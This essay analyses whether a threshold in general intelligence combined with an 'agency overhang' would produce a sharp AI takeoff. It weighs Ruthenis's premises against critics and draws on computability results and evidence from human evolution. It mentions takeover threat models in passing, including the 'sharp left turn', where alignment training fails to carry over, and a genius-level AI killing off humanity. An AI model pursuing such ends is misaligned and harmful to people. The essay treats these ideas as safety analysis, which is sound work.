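# Would a threshold in general intelligence and an agency overhang produce a sharp AI takeoff?

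## The argument and the terms it uses

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. Researchers have argued about its likely length since at least 2008, and their estimates run from days to decades. The length matters mainly for safety. If takeoff lasts many years, people can notice small failures in each generation of AI and correct them in the next. A *sharp takeoff*, which lasts days to months, would be over before anyone had learned much from its early stages.

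One argument for a sharp takeoff has two parts. The first is that general intelligence is a property that a system either has or lacks, and that today's AI lacks it. The second is that today's AI already has so much knowledge and computing power that the first system to gain the property would start far above human level. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), made this argument in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). That December, Ruthenis told a critic that the argument for a sharp discontinuity "routes through the binary nature of general intelligence + an agency overhang". Ruthenis added that one can reach both parts without relying on evolution, and that the argument doesn't depend on the brain's efficiency or the pace of chip-making. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defends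 a related argument about a kind of AI that nobody has yet invented.

### Basic terms

The AI systems discussed here are mostly *large language models* (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training is the automatic process that adjusts those numbers, usually in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent changes the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. The network picks up grammar and chemistry because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in. In *reinforcement learning*, the network attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

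An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions as circumstances change. For example, a system acts as an agent if it runs a faulty program, reads the error message and keeps trying repairs until the program works, but not if it only explains how to repair the program.

*General intelligence* here has a narrower meaning than usual: the ability to form concepts for any new domain and immediately plan with them, without trial and error in that domain. Ruthenis describes it as, among other things, a generator of rules of thumb, which lets a system quickly work out how to do well in an unfamiliar environment. Ruthenis also holds that every step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome, so general intelligence and the flexible pursuit of goals are the same ability. The second half of the argument depends on this less obvious claim. Ruthenis therefore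 treats the shortage of agency in today's AI as a sign that general intelligence is missing.

A *threshold* is a point at which a small further change in the ingredients makes a large difference to the result. An *overhang* is a stock of resources that builds up before anyone can use it, then becomes usable all at once. In an *agency overhang*, the resources are knowledge and computing power, and they become usable once AI can pursue goals flexibly.

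### The argument in five premises

Ruthenis spreads the reasoning over several parts of a long essay that is mostly about alignment. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. General intelligence is binary. A system has it or lacks it, with nothing in between.
2. Current AI lacks it.
3. Current AI already has far more knowledge and computing power than a minimal general intelligence needs.
4. The missing piece can arrive in one step, for instance through a new design or a new way of training.
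5. Once it arrives, the surplus turns into capability within about one training run, the single continuous process that produces a model.

Ruthenis does not hold all of these with the same confidence. The first is central to the position, though Ruthenis allows at one point that general intelligence might be only approximately binary. For the second, Ruthenis borrows psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is skill at applying what one has learned, and fluid intelligence, which is skill at working out what one has not learned. Ruthenis thinks LLMs have a great deal of crystallised intelligence and "zero fluid intelligence". Suppose someone tells an LLM that a made-up word, "vulpnftj", stands for minus one, and asks for three plus vulpnftj. The LLM answers two. Ruthenis thinks the network is filling in a template it already had, and suggests that LLMs do everything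 this way, with templates far more abstract than arithmetic. Yet Ruthenis also admits to nervously rechecking this view on seeing what LLMs produce, and concedes that nobody can reliably tell from outside whether a system lacks general intelligence or has a weak form of it. Ruthenis says only that we "may" be in an overhang.

All of this concerned the LLMs of 2023, so anyone who uses the argument now has to check premises 2 and 3 again for newer systems.

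Premises 1 and 2 alone imply that a change in the way AI works still lies ahead, which is enough to raise doubts about safety methods tested only on today's systems, but they don't imply anything about speed. Ruthenis grants that a newly formed general intelligence could start out weak. It might have little computing power, it might be used only rarely, older habits might override it, or the wider system might not yet be skilled at directing it. Humans, for example, hunted and gathered for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size.

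Premises 3 and 5 close that gap. If the network in which general intelligence forms is already huge, Ruthenis expects it to go from weak to strongly superhuman "within a few steps of a single training run". A step is one round of adjustment to the network's numbers, and a large run has many thousands of them, so this claim is much stronger than premise 5 as stated above. Premise 4 matters for a similar reason. Even a binary property might first appear in a small laboratory prototype, which its makers would then spend years enlarging, so the argument works only if the property appears in a system that already has the surplus.

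The argument for a sharp takeoff needs all five premises. If premise 1 is false, the surplus still exists, but each partial gain in agency would release part of it, perhaps quickly, though with warning. If premise 2 is false, we have already passed the threshold, and any jump it caused has already happened. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance. This is the chance of a sharp takeoff by this route only; there are others, such as AI that rapidly improves its own design.

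The wider case for danger does not depend on a sharp takeoff. In the same December 2023 exchange, Ruthenis said that fast takeoff was plausible but not essential, because an AI at the level of a human genius would probably be enough to kill off humanity even if it could not improve itself. The essay similarly allows that an AI that stalls slightly above human ability could be dangerous, because people would have no tools ready to counter it. This conclusion does not require premises 3 and 5, but it does depend on claims about what goals such an AI would have and how much harm it could do.

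### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who argue about sudden progress in AI often have different events in mind. One is *mechanistic discontinuity*, in which the network starts to work in a new way, whether or not its behaviour changes at once. Premises 1 and 2 predict this, and much of the disagreement is about whether there is any reason to expect it. In a 2021 discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published as a transcript, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear bombs were exceptional because they relied on new physics, whereas nobody would expect anything special to happen on the day ordinary bombs grew big enough to demolish a football stadium. Shah supposed that for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a fast takeoff, general intelligence was the equivalent of the new physics, but he was unconvinced that it differed in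 kind from what neural networks already do. His own starting estimate for such an exceptional jump was about 5%. Rob Bensinger, arguing the other side, replied that the precedent was human beings, who can do biochemistry and particle physics although nothing in their ancestors' surroundings called for either. That fairly answers the charge that the idea is mysterious, but it leaves open whether the human ability came from a new mechanism or from more of an old one.

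A *capability discontinuity* is a jump in what a system can do, well above the earlier trend. It can happen without any new mechanism. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Such a reaction levels off if each fission causes, on average, less than one further fission, and keeps growing if it causes more than one. Fermi calculated that the pile would pass an average of one between the 56th and 57th layers, and it did. At 1.0006 the intensity doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, so the intensity grew about 16,000-fold. At 0.9994 the reaction would have levelled off, although the uranium atoms would have split in the same way. The example is good evidence that smooth inputs can have abrupt results. By itself it gives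 no reason to think that AI has such a critical value, and nobody in AI can calculate one the way Fermi did.

The remaining sense is a rise in the rate of progress. Each advance follows from the one before, so there need be no jump, but the advances come faster and faster. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described such a process in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). In it, AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again perhaps three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year, so in practice some physical or human limit would have to break the pattern. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, similarly considers AI that compresses a century of technological progress into a few years.

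Neither of these last two scenarios requires a threshold in general intelligence. Even very rapid progress is therefore weak evidence for Ruthenis's argument, in which a change inside the system produces a jump in ability because of the overhang.

### Where the argument comes from

Both halves of the argument go back to a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky held on a blog in late 2008, later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected AI to advance gradually, much as farming and industry had. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team was far ahead of its time, but it displaced nobody and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small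 insights" from a large community. Yudkowsky thought that the progress of an AI able to improve itself would be flat below some threshold and explosive above it. In one instalment, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he took the gulf between humans and chimpanzees as a slight hint that general intelligence works like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added", though he allowed that the gulf might be the sum of many changes. He also described an overhang in computing speed. Processors ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so whoever discovered how to make computers think could set off a "huge, discontinuous jolt". This early version of the overhang did not include knowledge.

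Knowledge and skill entered the argument in the exchanges between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the first of which was published on 22 November 2021 by MIRI (2021), the research institute where Yudkowsky works. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected the period after AI matched human output to last "~1 year rather than weeks". He reasoned that if generality is useful, designers will build it in as early as they can, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky called this very plausible but not necessary, because a system that became general might already have many shallow skills from its training. He pointed out that when primates started to think deeply, they could not write code as well as Codex, a coding model of the time. He was describing the agency overhang,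 though he did not use that term. The following year, in *A central AI alignment problem*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gave the expected break a name that stuck, the "sharp left turn". He meant the moment when AI systems begin to work really well in domains far beyond their training, while the training that had kept them in line fails to carry over. He was explicit that this need not involve AI rewriting itself, although it could happen that way. He observed that humans outstrip the other animals even though they cannot redesign their own brains.

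## Why general intelligence might be all-or-nothing

Premise 1 treats general intelligence as all-or-nothing, whereas people usually talk about ability as a matter of degree. They say that one pupil is better at mathematics than another, or that one chess program is stronger than the last. Ruthenis concedes that the claim may seem idiosyncratic, since human thought is messy and poorly understood. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* therefore starts with two analogies from mathematics to establish that all-or-nothing properties exist.

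### Turing-completeness

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a short list of rules and an endless paper tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one square, looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, changes state and moves along the tape. Some of these machines are *universal*, meaning they can carry out the steps of any other such machine whose description is written on the tape. Computer scientists call a system *Turing-complete* if it could do the same, given enough memory and time. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which nearly all of them accept, a Turing-complete system can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

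Microsoft Excel's formula language became able, in principle, to express any computation with the addition of LAMBDA, announced in December 2020. Before that, users could combine Excel's own functions in formulas but couldn't define new ones in the formula language. LAMBDA lets them define a function that calls itself. Microsoft Research gave the example of a function that reverses text by taking off the first letter, reversing the rest, and putting the first letter at the end. To reverse "cat" it must reverse "at", and to reverse "at" it must reverse "t", which needs no work. Because the function repeats as often as necessary, one short definition handles text of any length.

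The computer scientist Felienne Hermans had earlier built a working Turing machine in a spreadsheet, with a new row for each step. It fell just short of Turing-completeness because, as Microsoft Research pointed out, it has to stop when the sheet runs out of rows. Every real computer also runs out of memory eventually, so strictly speaking none is Turing-complete. By convention, people ignore this limit and ask only whether the rules would be sufficient if someone kept adding memory.

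Ruthenis argues that a system just short of the threshold is qualitatively less capable than one just past it. That is correct about what each can compute, but it is a poor guide to how useful each is. Excel was the world's most widely used programming language before its formulas were Turing-complete. By Microsoft Research's count, people who write Excel formulas outnumber C, C++, C#, Java and Python programmers combined by about ten to one. Most of what they wanted from a spreadsheet didn't require Turing-completeness.

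### Probability theory

The second analogy concerns reasoning under uncertainty. Suppose you use numbers to represent how plausible things are, and you set a few basic requirements, such as that two valid ways of working out the same answer give the same number. You can derive the ordinary rules of probability from these requirements. Ruthenis cites the textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which sets out the derivation, and concludes that anything that reasons correctly from limited information must reason in this one way.

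The Turing analogy shows that some capabilities are binary, and the probability analogy shows that some have only one correct form. Ruthenis fairly calls these analogies "existence proofs", but they don't show that general intelligence has either property.

The probability analogy also gives less support to a threshold than it first appears to. Ruthenis writes that any departure from the rules produces a badly malfunctioning system, but a small departure can do little harm. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely and no rain is 50% likely should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost $110 and pay $100, so the buyer loses $10 whatever the weather. If the estimate for rain were 51% instead, the buyer would still lose for certain, but only $1. Even when only one method is exactly correct,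 many others can be nearly correct and work nearly as well, and in that case a system could approach the correct method gradually.

### From mathematics to minds

Ruthenis argues that human thought seems to be Turing-complete. We can imagine any mathematical object, and we can bundle a mass of detail into a new object with its own rules, as when we treat many individual traders as a market. A ball follows different rules from its particles, and people can master both. Some systems are too big to hold in the head, but pen and paper help, and Ruthenis considers the remaining limit one of quantity. Ruthenis also argues that any capable agent would need this ability because the world is larger than the agent's mind. The agent has to summarise, and it can't know in advance what sort of object the next useful summary will be.

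The physicist David Deutsch had made a similar case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in passages collected in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. Deutsch argued that people can understand anything that is explicable, because computers or pencil and paper can make up for a lack of speed or memory. He expected AI to arrive "in a jump to universality" from something much less powerful, and thought chatbots could become much better at imitating people without getting any closer to universality.

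Readers in that discussion objected that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. One remarked that a kindergartner could learn to shuffle the symbols of Boolean logic, and so perform any computational operation, without knowing what the operations were for. This is a good objection to equating understanding with Turing-completeness, but Deutsch didn't equate them. He wrote that computers and brains were already universal in the computational sense, and that the ability to explain things was a further kind of universality that computers still lacked.

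In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said that human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered that brains are general "in the Turing Machine sense", meaning that with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. He said that AI models are also "approximate Turing Machines". If this is the sense of generality that matters, AI models have already crossed the threshold, so Ruthenis can't accept Hassabis's defence of general intelligence as it stands.

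LeCun and three co-authors replied at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are even roughly Turing-complete, and argue that even if they are, limited memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who plays badly compared with programs that are not especially hard to write. But this example is about performance, whereas Ruthenis's claim is about what people can come to understand, and people wrote those programs. The argument about the fraction of problems isn't decisive either, because nearly all possible problems are patternless and no agent in an orderly world would need to solve them. Still, Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a system can be Turing-complete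 in principle and have almost any level of ability in practice.

### A planner that can use any concept

Ruthenis agrees that Turing-completeness doesn't amount to a mind. In the comments under the essay, a reader who goes by cfoster0 pressed the point, and Ruthenis answered with a definition in two parts:

1. a mechanism that can construct arbitrary mathematical objects, so that the system can describe any new environment to itself;
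2. a planner that can take any object the mechanism constructs and use it to choose actions.

Ruthenis calls the planner "general intelligence" and treats the mechanism as its prerequisite. The planner is supposed to be all-or-nothing because the mechanism is.

A system with the mechanism but not the planner might build an accurate model of a new environment and still be unable to act on it, because its habits of action formed around older concepts and don't use the new ones. It would need practice, real or simulated, before the new knowledge affected its behaviour. According to Ruthenis, the planner removes that delay because it "scales as fast as the world-model". The planner in turn needs new concepts to do better than trial and error, and building those concepts ahead of time is wasted effort if there is no planner to use them.

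In Ruthenis's example, you have lost all memory of tic-tac-toe. Someone tells you the rules: two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. You have an hour to think before playing several rounds against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects you to win easily, and asks how someone who has never played could do that.

You might notice that the grid has eight winning lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. The centre square lies on four of them, each corner on three, and each remaining square on two, so the centre is probably a good first move. If the opponent has two in a line and the third square is empty, you should take it. If you can threaten two lines at once, you will win, because the opponent can block only one. You can work all of this out from the rules. Ruthenis grants that you would also play some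 games in your head, but thinks the analysis would come first, so that even your imagined games wouldn't start from random moves.

Psychologists have since run something close to this experiment. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how more than 1,000 people thought about 121 new variants of tic-tac-toe and similar games, with different boards and rules for winning. In one part, 238 participants saw only the written rules and an empty board, and estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw or in a win for the first player. Across the 78 games for which the researchers could calculate the correct answers, those answers accounted for about 62% of the variation in people's average estimates, which is fairly good for people who had never played.

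The researchers then looked for a computer model that would give the same answers as the participants. The best one considers only the next move. It scores each possible move by how far that move advances the player's own line and how much it hinders the opponent, then chooses with some randomness. It plays about six games against itself this way and estimates the odds from the results. This simple procedure explained 81% of the variation in people's estimates, about as much as any model could, given the noise in the data. A model that searched about five moves ahead explained 65%, and one that moved at random explained 47%.

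These results support Ruthenis's description of people as using sensible rules of thumb from the outset, rather than starting with random moves. But a shallow search and a few imagined games were enough to reproduce the behaviour, with no sign of a powerful universal algorithm. Ruthenis could fairly reply that the researchers wrote the scoring rule themselves. In doing so, they turned a set of rules into a sense of what counts as progress, which is the step that general intelligence is supposed to explain. The games also resembled ones the participants already knew, so the study can't show how people would cope with something wholly unfamiliar.

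Another problem with using the example as evidence for a threshold is that programs that play many different games can already start from rules alone. A popular method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out large numbers of continuations and favours the moves that lead to wins. In Collins and colleagues' tests, it took almost 40,000 times as long as the simple model of human play. This is a difference in efficiency, and many intermediate designs are possible. "Without trial and error" is also a matter of degree, because a planner can use more or fewer imagined trials.

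### Is the bar too low?

Ruthenis notes in the essay that Turing-completeness and the rules of probability are both "low bars" and does not treat this as a problem, but cfoster0 saw it as the main weakness of the analogy. A computer with a single kind of instruction can be Turing-complete. So is Rule 110, a pattern of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Ordinary computers met this bar decades ago, and for practical purposes there is no higher one. cfoster0 asked why, if general intelligence is similar, we should suppose that the threshold is still ahead. The neural networks of 1995 might already have passed it.

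Later work has made this objection stronger. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the right instructions, is a general-purpose computer. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) extended the result to untrained networks.

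Their method relies on an old kind of computing system that works on a string of symbols. At each step, it reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string, and drops one from the front. One such system, with 1,857 rules, can simulate a universal Turing machine. A language model is therefore universal if it applies every one of those rules correctly and its output is repeatedly fed back in. The researchers found a prompt that made Meta's Llama 4 get every rule right. They repeated the test on networks whose weights were still random, training only a codebook that translates the symbols into inputs and the outputs back into symbols. Networks above a certain small size also applied every rule correctly.

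Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training doesn't expand what a language model can compute. It improves what they call programmability, the ease of finding an input that produces the behaviour you want. A random network and a trained one are both Turing-complete, so Turing-completeness can't explain any of the practical difference between them. As cfoster0 wrote three years earlier, a system's ability to run any program doesn't make useful programs easy to find.

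Ruthenis can reply that these results concern only the mechanism, and that general intelligence is the planner. But cfoster0 also gave an example of a universal planner, AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra binary digit of length, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. AIXI can plan with any concept that a program can express, so it seems to satisfy both parts of Ruthenis's definition. But it is impossible to run because there are infinitely many programs to consider. According to cfoster0, the cut-down versions that computers can run have brought far smaller gains than other improvements in AI.

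Ruthenis makes almost the same argument about LLMs. To explain why they might never become generally intelligent in practice, Ruthenis quotes a passage about algorithms such as AIXI that solve AI in theory but "require computers bigger than the universe". Ruthenis says that larger and larger LLMs might reach full generality in the limit, but only with an impractical amount of compute. This seems right, and it creates a problem for premise 1. If universality that requires so much compute doesn't count, then part of what Ruthenis means by general intelligence is efficiency, and efficiency normally comes in degrees.

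In the comments, Ruthenis replied that the planner is worthwhile only on top of a complicated model of the world and a large stock of rules of thumb. On this view, it forms once a "critical mass" of these has built up, which puts the threshold far above anything from 1995. Ruthenis cited the history of AI as evidence. If a simple universal planner were useful at low complexity, programmers would have found it by hand last century, and the same algorithm would now be sorting lists and recognising images. Instead, attempts to write intelligence by hand failed, and progress came only with machine learning.

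The history doesn't clearly favour Ruthenis. cfoster0 replied that a low threshold doesn't imply that crossing it would be easy or immediately useful. A universal machine can still need a great deal of data, engineering and experience before it does anything well. Handwritten AI also had some successes, including planning algorithms, proof assistants and algebra software, each using a method suited to its task. We would expect this pattern if most of the value lies in particular methods and accumulated knowledge.

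To locate the disagreement, cfoster0 asked whether the threshold was supposed to be in a mind's architecture, in the algorithm that runs on it, or in the content the algorithm learns. Architecture has a sharp but low threshold, and content, though enormously important, accumulates gradually. Ruthenis's argument therefore needs the threshold to be in the algorithm, and Ruthenis replied that general intelligence is an algorithm that systematically produces the other improvements. cfoster0 agreed that general strategies of this kind exist, such as the scientific method, but thought they were too abstract to produce most of those improvements.

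The probability analogy could support Ruthenis's argument if it carried over to planning. If there were exactly one efficient way to plan with new concepts, and everything close to it were far slower, then efficiency would have a sharp threshold. Nobody has proved this. Towards the end of the exchange, Ruthenis suggested that the discussion might not get further without mathematical frameworks and empirical tests.

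### What the world would look like without a threshold

At the start of that exchange, cfoster0 asked what Ruthenis would expect to observe if no threshold existed. Ruthenis answered that minds would be collections of specialised abilities that differed between species. We would see octopuses carry out sequences of actions that reliably benefited them, and we would be unable to work out why. The universe would be full of processes that were impossible for us to understand, not just difficult. But people seem able to understand any animal's behaviour, and science hasn't run into anything it can't model. Ruthenis takes this as a sign that humans are fully general.

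Ruthenis deserves credit for naming observations that would count against the view, but the test is weak. One commenter replied, "We don't know what we don't know", and Goldfeder and colleagues raise the same objection about blind spots. A process wholly beyond human understanding might look like noise to us, or we might not notice it. The octopus case is a better test, because we could at least see that something was working. Even so, people might be able to explain every animal simply because they have more of the same abilities that animals have.

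cfoster0 also replied that much of the world *was* incomprehensible at first. People came to understand it over many generations by accumulating language, instruments and ideas. Ruthenis thinks this accumulation itself required the threshold. People's present understanding of the world is consistent with both views, so resolving the dispute depends on the evidence from animals and early humans.

### A binary property that arrives gradually

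Rohin Shah, who doubted in 2021 that general intelligence was anything like new physics, takes a middle position in the same comments. He agrees that universality is binary, but he expects a system to become universal when continuous quantities, such as the complexity and generality of its rules of thumb, pass a certain level. Those quantities would be only slightly higher just after that point than just before it, so he sees no reason for capability to jump there. He expects adaptability and the pursuit of goals, two other abilities that Ruthenis ties to general intelligence, to increase continuously. In 2023 he already thought it plausible that LLMs had what universality requires.

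Ruthenis answered that a system becomes self-sustaining once it is universal, because it no longer needs something outside it to correct its rules of thumb and can keep building new concepts from its earlier ones. Shah accepted that this could start a new feedback loop, but didn't see why it should be much stronger than the loops already driving AI research.

Language models are an example of the kind of approach that Shah describes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how the power of an idealised transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, depends on how much working it may write down before answering. With no working, and assuming some standard conjectures, it can't solve every problem of the form "does a route connect these two points on a map of one-way streets?" If the number of written steps grows only with the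 logarithm of the length of the question, the model gains little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can imitate any machine that has a fixed, finite memory. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly those problems that ordinary computers can solve in a similarly bounded time. The model is Turing-complete only when there is no bound on the working, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms. A real model always has some bound, so giving it more room to work lets it do more without ever taking it across the threshold.

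Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay, who thought it strange to give GPT-4 a score of zero for general intelligence, suggested an analogy with the infinite series 1 + r + r² + r³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − r) if r is between 0 and 1. We can think of r as the average number of further useful ideas that each idea leads to.

| r | Total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
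| 1 | no limit |

In this arithmetic, which also governed Fermi's reactor, the total is either finite or unlimited, a distinction as binary as Turing-completeness. But if r rose steadily, anyone watching would see the total climb from 2 to 5 to 10 to 100 and would have plenty of warning.

In this picture, the threshold depends on the series running forever. After 100 terms, the total is about 63 for r = 0.99, exactly 100 for r = 1, and about 170 for r = 1.01, which are only differences of degree. After 1,000 terms, the totals are about 100, 1,000 and 2.1 million, and the threshold is unmistakable. So a system slightly past the threshold may look much like one slightly short of it for a long time. How long depends on how quickly each idea leads to the next.

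This is consistent with what Ruthenis says about people. Shah pointed out that humans have the property and still can't take over the world, and asked why an AI that gained it wouldn't also end up at human level or below. Ruthenis replied that human general intelligence has only a brain's worth of computing power and can't freely rewrite the instincts around it, and that there is no reason for an AI to stop at the same limits. That may be so, but this attributes the AI's advantage to its resources, and the property itself doesn't guarantee any minimum level of performance. Another commenter, who accepted the threshold, compared humans to programming languages that are Turing-complete but extremely hard to use, because we barely meet the threshold and need years of education to become aeronautical engineers.

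A system that lacks the property can still perform well, as Excel's long success shows, but some tasks will stay beyond it however much memory or time it gets. A jump also requires a single change that carries a system a long way. In the series, raising r from 0.98 to 0.99 would double the total, while raising it from 0.5 to 1.01 would turn a total of 2 into unlimited growth. Neither analogy shows which kind of change AI research is likely to produce, because both describe finished systems and not the process of building them.

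## What human evolution says about a threshold

Evolution is the only known process that has produced minds able to do science, so both sides look to it for evidence about how such minds arise. They start from the same facts. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Chimpanzees use tools, and their young learn local techniques, such as fishing for termites with a stem of grass, from their elders. But only humans built farms, laboratories and power stations.

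### How much the brain changed

The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is small. According to *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), comparable stretches of the two genomes are about 98.6% identical. The remaining differences come from about 22 million mutations in each lineage since the split, most of which probably have no effect.

But the human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Neuroscientists often compare neuron counts instead of volume, especially in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning.

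| Species | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|
| Human | about 16 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Baboon and macaque | 1 to 3 billion |

The animal figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers*, and those for the great apes are estimates. The human figure comes from a 2024 review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and is rough. The review cites three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, and within each study some people had about twice as many as others.

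In other respects the human cortex looks like an ape's. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) describes the same layers and proportions of cell types in both, and concludes that humans have more of the repeating units that make up all ape cortex. Small genetic changes might be enough to add these units. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports that in the cells that give rise to neurons, one phase of cell division takes 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 in chimpanzees. It suggests that slight changes in gene regulation helped enlarge the brain by prolonging its growth before birth.

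### Mechanism, scale and culture

Ruthenis thinks that human brains can learn an algorithm for general intelligence that chimpanzee brains can't. *Darwin's mistake* (2008), by Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, makes the psychological case for a new mechanism. It argues that animals respond to what they can perceive, while only humans reason about abstract relations, such as the one a key has to a lock and a tin-opener has to a tin. Pigeons and baboons, for example, can learn to tell a display of sixteen identical pictures from one of sixteen different pictures, but they do worse as the number of pictures falls. Penn and colleagues concluded that the animals were judging how varied the display looked, not whether the pictures were the same or different. If a mechanism of this kind explains the human leap, an AI without it would stay limited however much it knew, and acquiring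 it would give the AI a wide range of abilities.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, the neuroscientist who developed the modern method of counting neurons, argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, which she co-wrote, explains that the human brain has the expected mass for its number of neurons and the usual primate share of them in the cortex, so only the total number is exceptional. If scale explains the leap, AI should improve steadily as developers add computing power. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI, thinks AI has already improved in this way. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he estimates that matching a human brain's first 32 years of learning would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on today's chips. He puts the training of GPT-4 at about 10²⁵ and says AI began to match people at about this scale,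 which he counts as a success for his view. However, his range spans a factor of a hundred, and Ruthenis doubts that operations in a brain and on a chip are comparable at all.

The neuron counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that scale alone separates humans from apes. The lowest human count in the three studies, 7.2 billion, is below the estimate for chimpanzees. The counting methods differ too much for a firm comparison, but a person with half the average number of neurons is evidently still far more capable than an ape. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that natural selection can change the size of organs quickly. If an early hominid's brain only had to grow fourfold to become human, it would have taken much less than five million years, so he concludes that most of the difference must lie in better algorithms. This inference is reasonable but not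 secure, because a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that our ancestors had to overcome a shortage of energy before their brains could grow.

The cultural explanation attributes most of the difference to something outside the individual brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people aren't especially good at solving problems alone and depend on know-how that earlier generations built up. European explorers repeatedly starved or fell ill in places where local people lived well, because they hadn't learned how to find and prepare the food. On this view, language matters largely because it lets people learn from each other, as the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue in *A Better Ape*. For AI, the decisive step would then be gaining access to accumulated knowledge,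 which LLMs get in pretraining.

### Evidence that could separate them

The archaeological record counts against the idea that a new mechanism is enough to make a species powerful. People with broadly modern anatomy appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began about 12,000 years ago and modern science is only a few centuries old. Geneticists estimate that the oldest splits between living human populations go back more than 200,000 years, and children from all of these populations can learn algebra, so the biological capacity for science is probably at least that old. For more than nine-tenths of the time since then, nobody farmed. This delay is consistent with a new mechanism that needed culture before it could do much, but also with culture being the main cause of human power.

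Children who grow up without language provide a more direct test. The best-known cases, such as Genie, a girl found in Los Angeles in 1970 after years locked in a room, are hard to interpret because the children had suffered terrible abuse. Deaf children with loving families but no access to a sign language are better evidence. They invent gestures, known as home sign, but these don't do everything a language does. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on adult home signers in Nicaragua who held jobs and handled money. They could reliably match a set of objects only up to about three. Yudkowsky offers thirty-seven as an example of a concept that humans can grasp and chimpanzees can't represent at all, but humans seem to need someone to teach them to count first.

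Evidence from Nicaragua also supports the other side. Schools for deaf children opened in Managua from the late 1970s, and the pupils pooled their home signs. Within about a decade, younger children had turned the mixture into a language with its own grammar, without being taught one. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas later tested whether signers understood that another person could hold a false belief. Adults from the first group of pupils did worse than younger signers who had learned the richer, later form of the language, but they improved over the next two years as they learned more words for mental states. So language gave these adults a way of reasoning that their brains hadn't supplied unaided. But children had created that language almost from nothing, and no community of apes has done anything similar.

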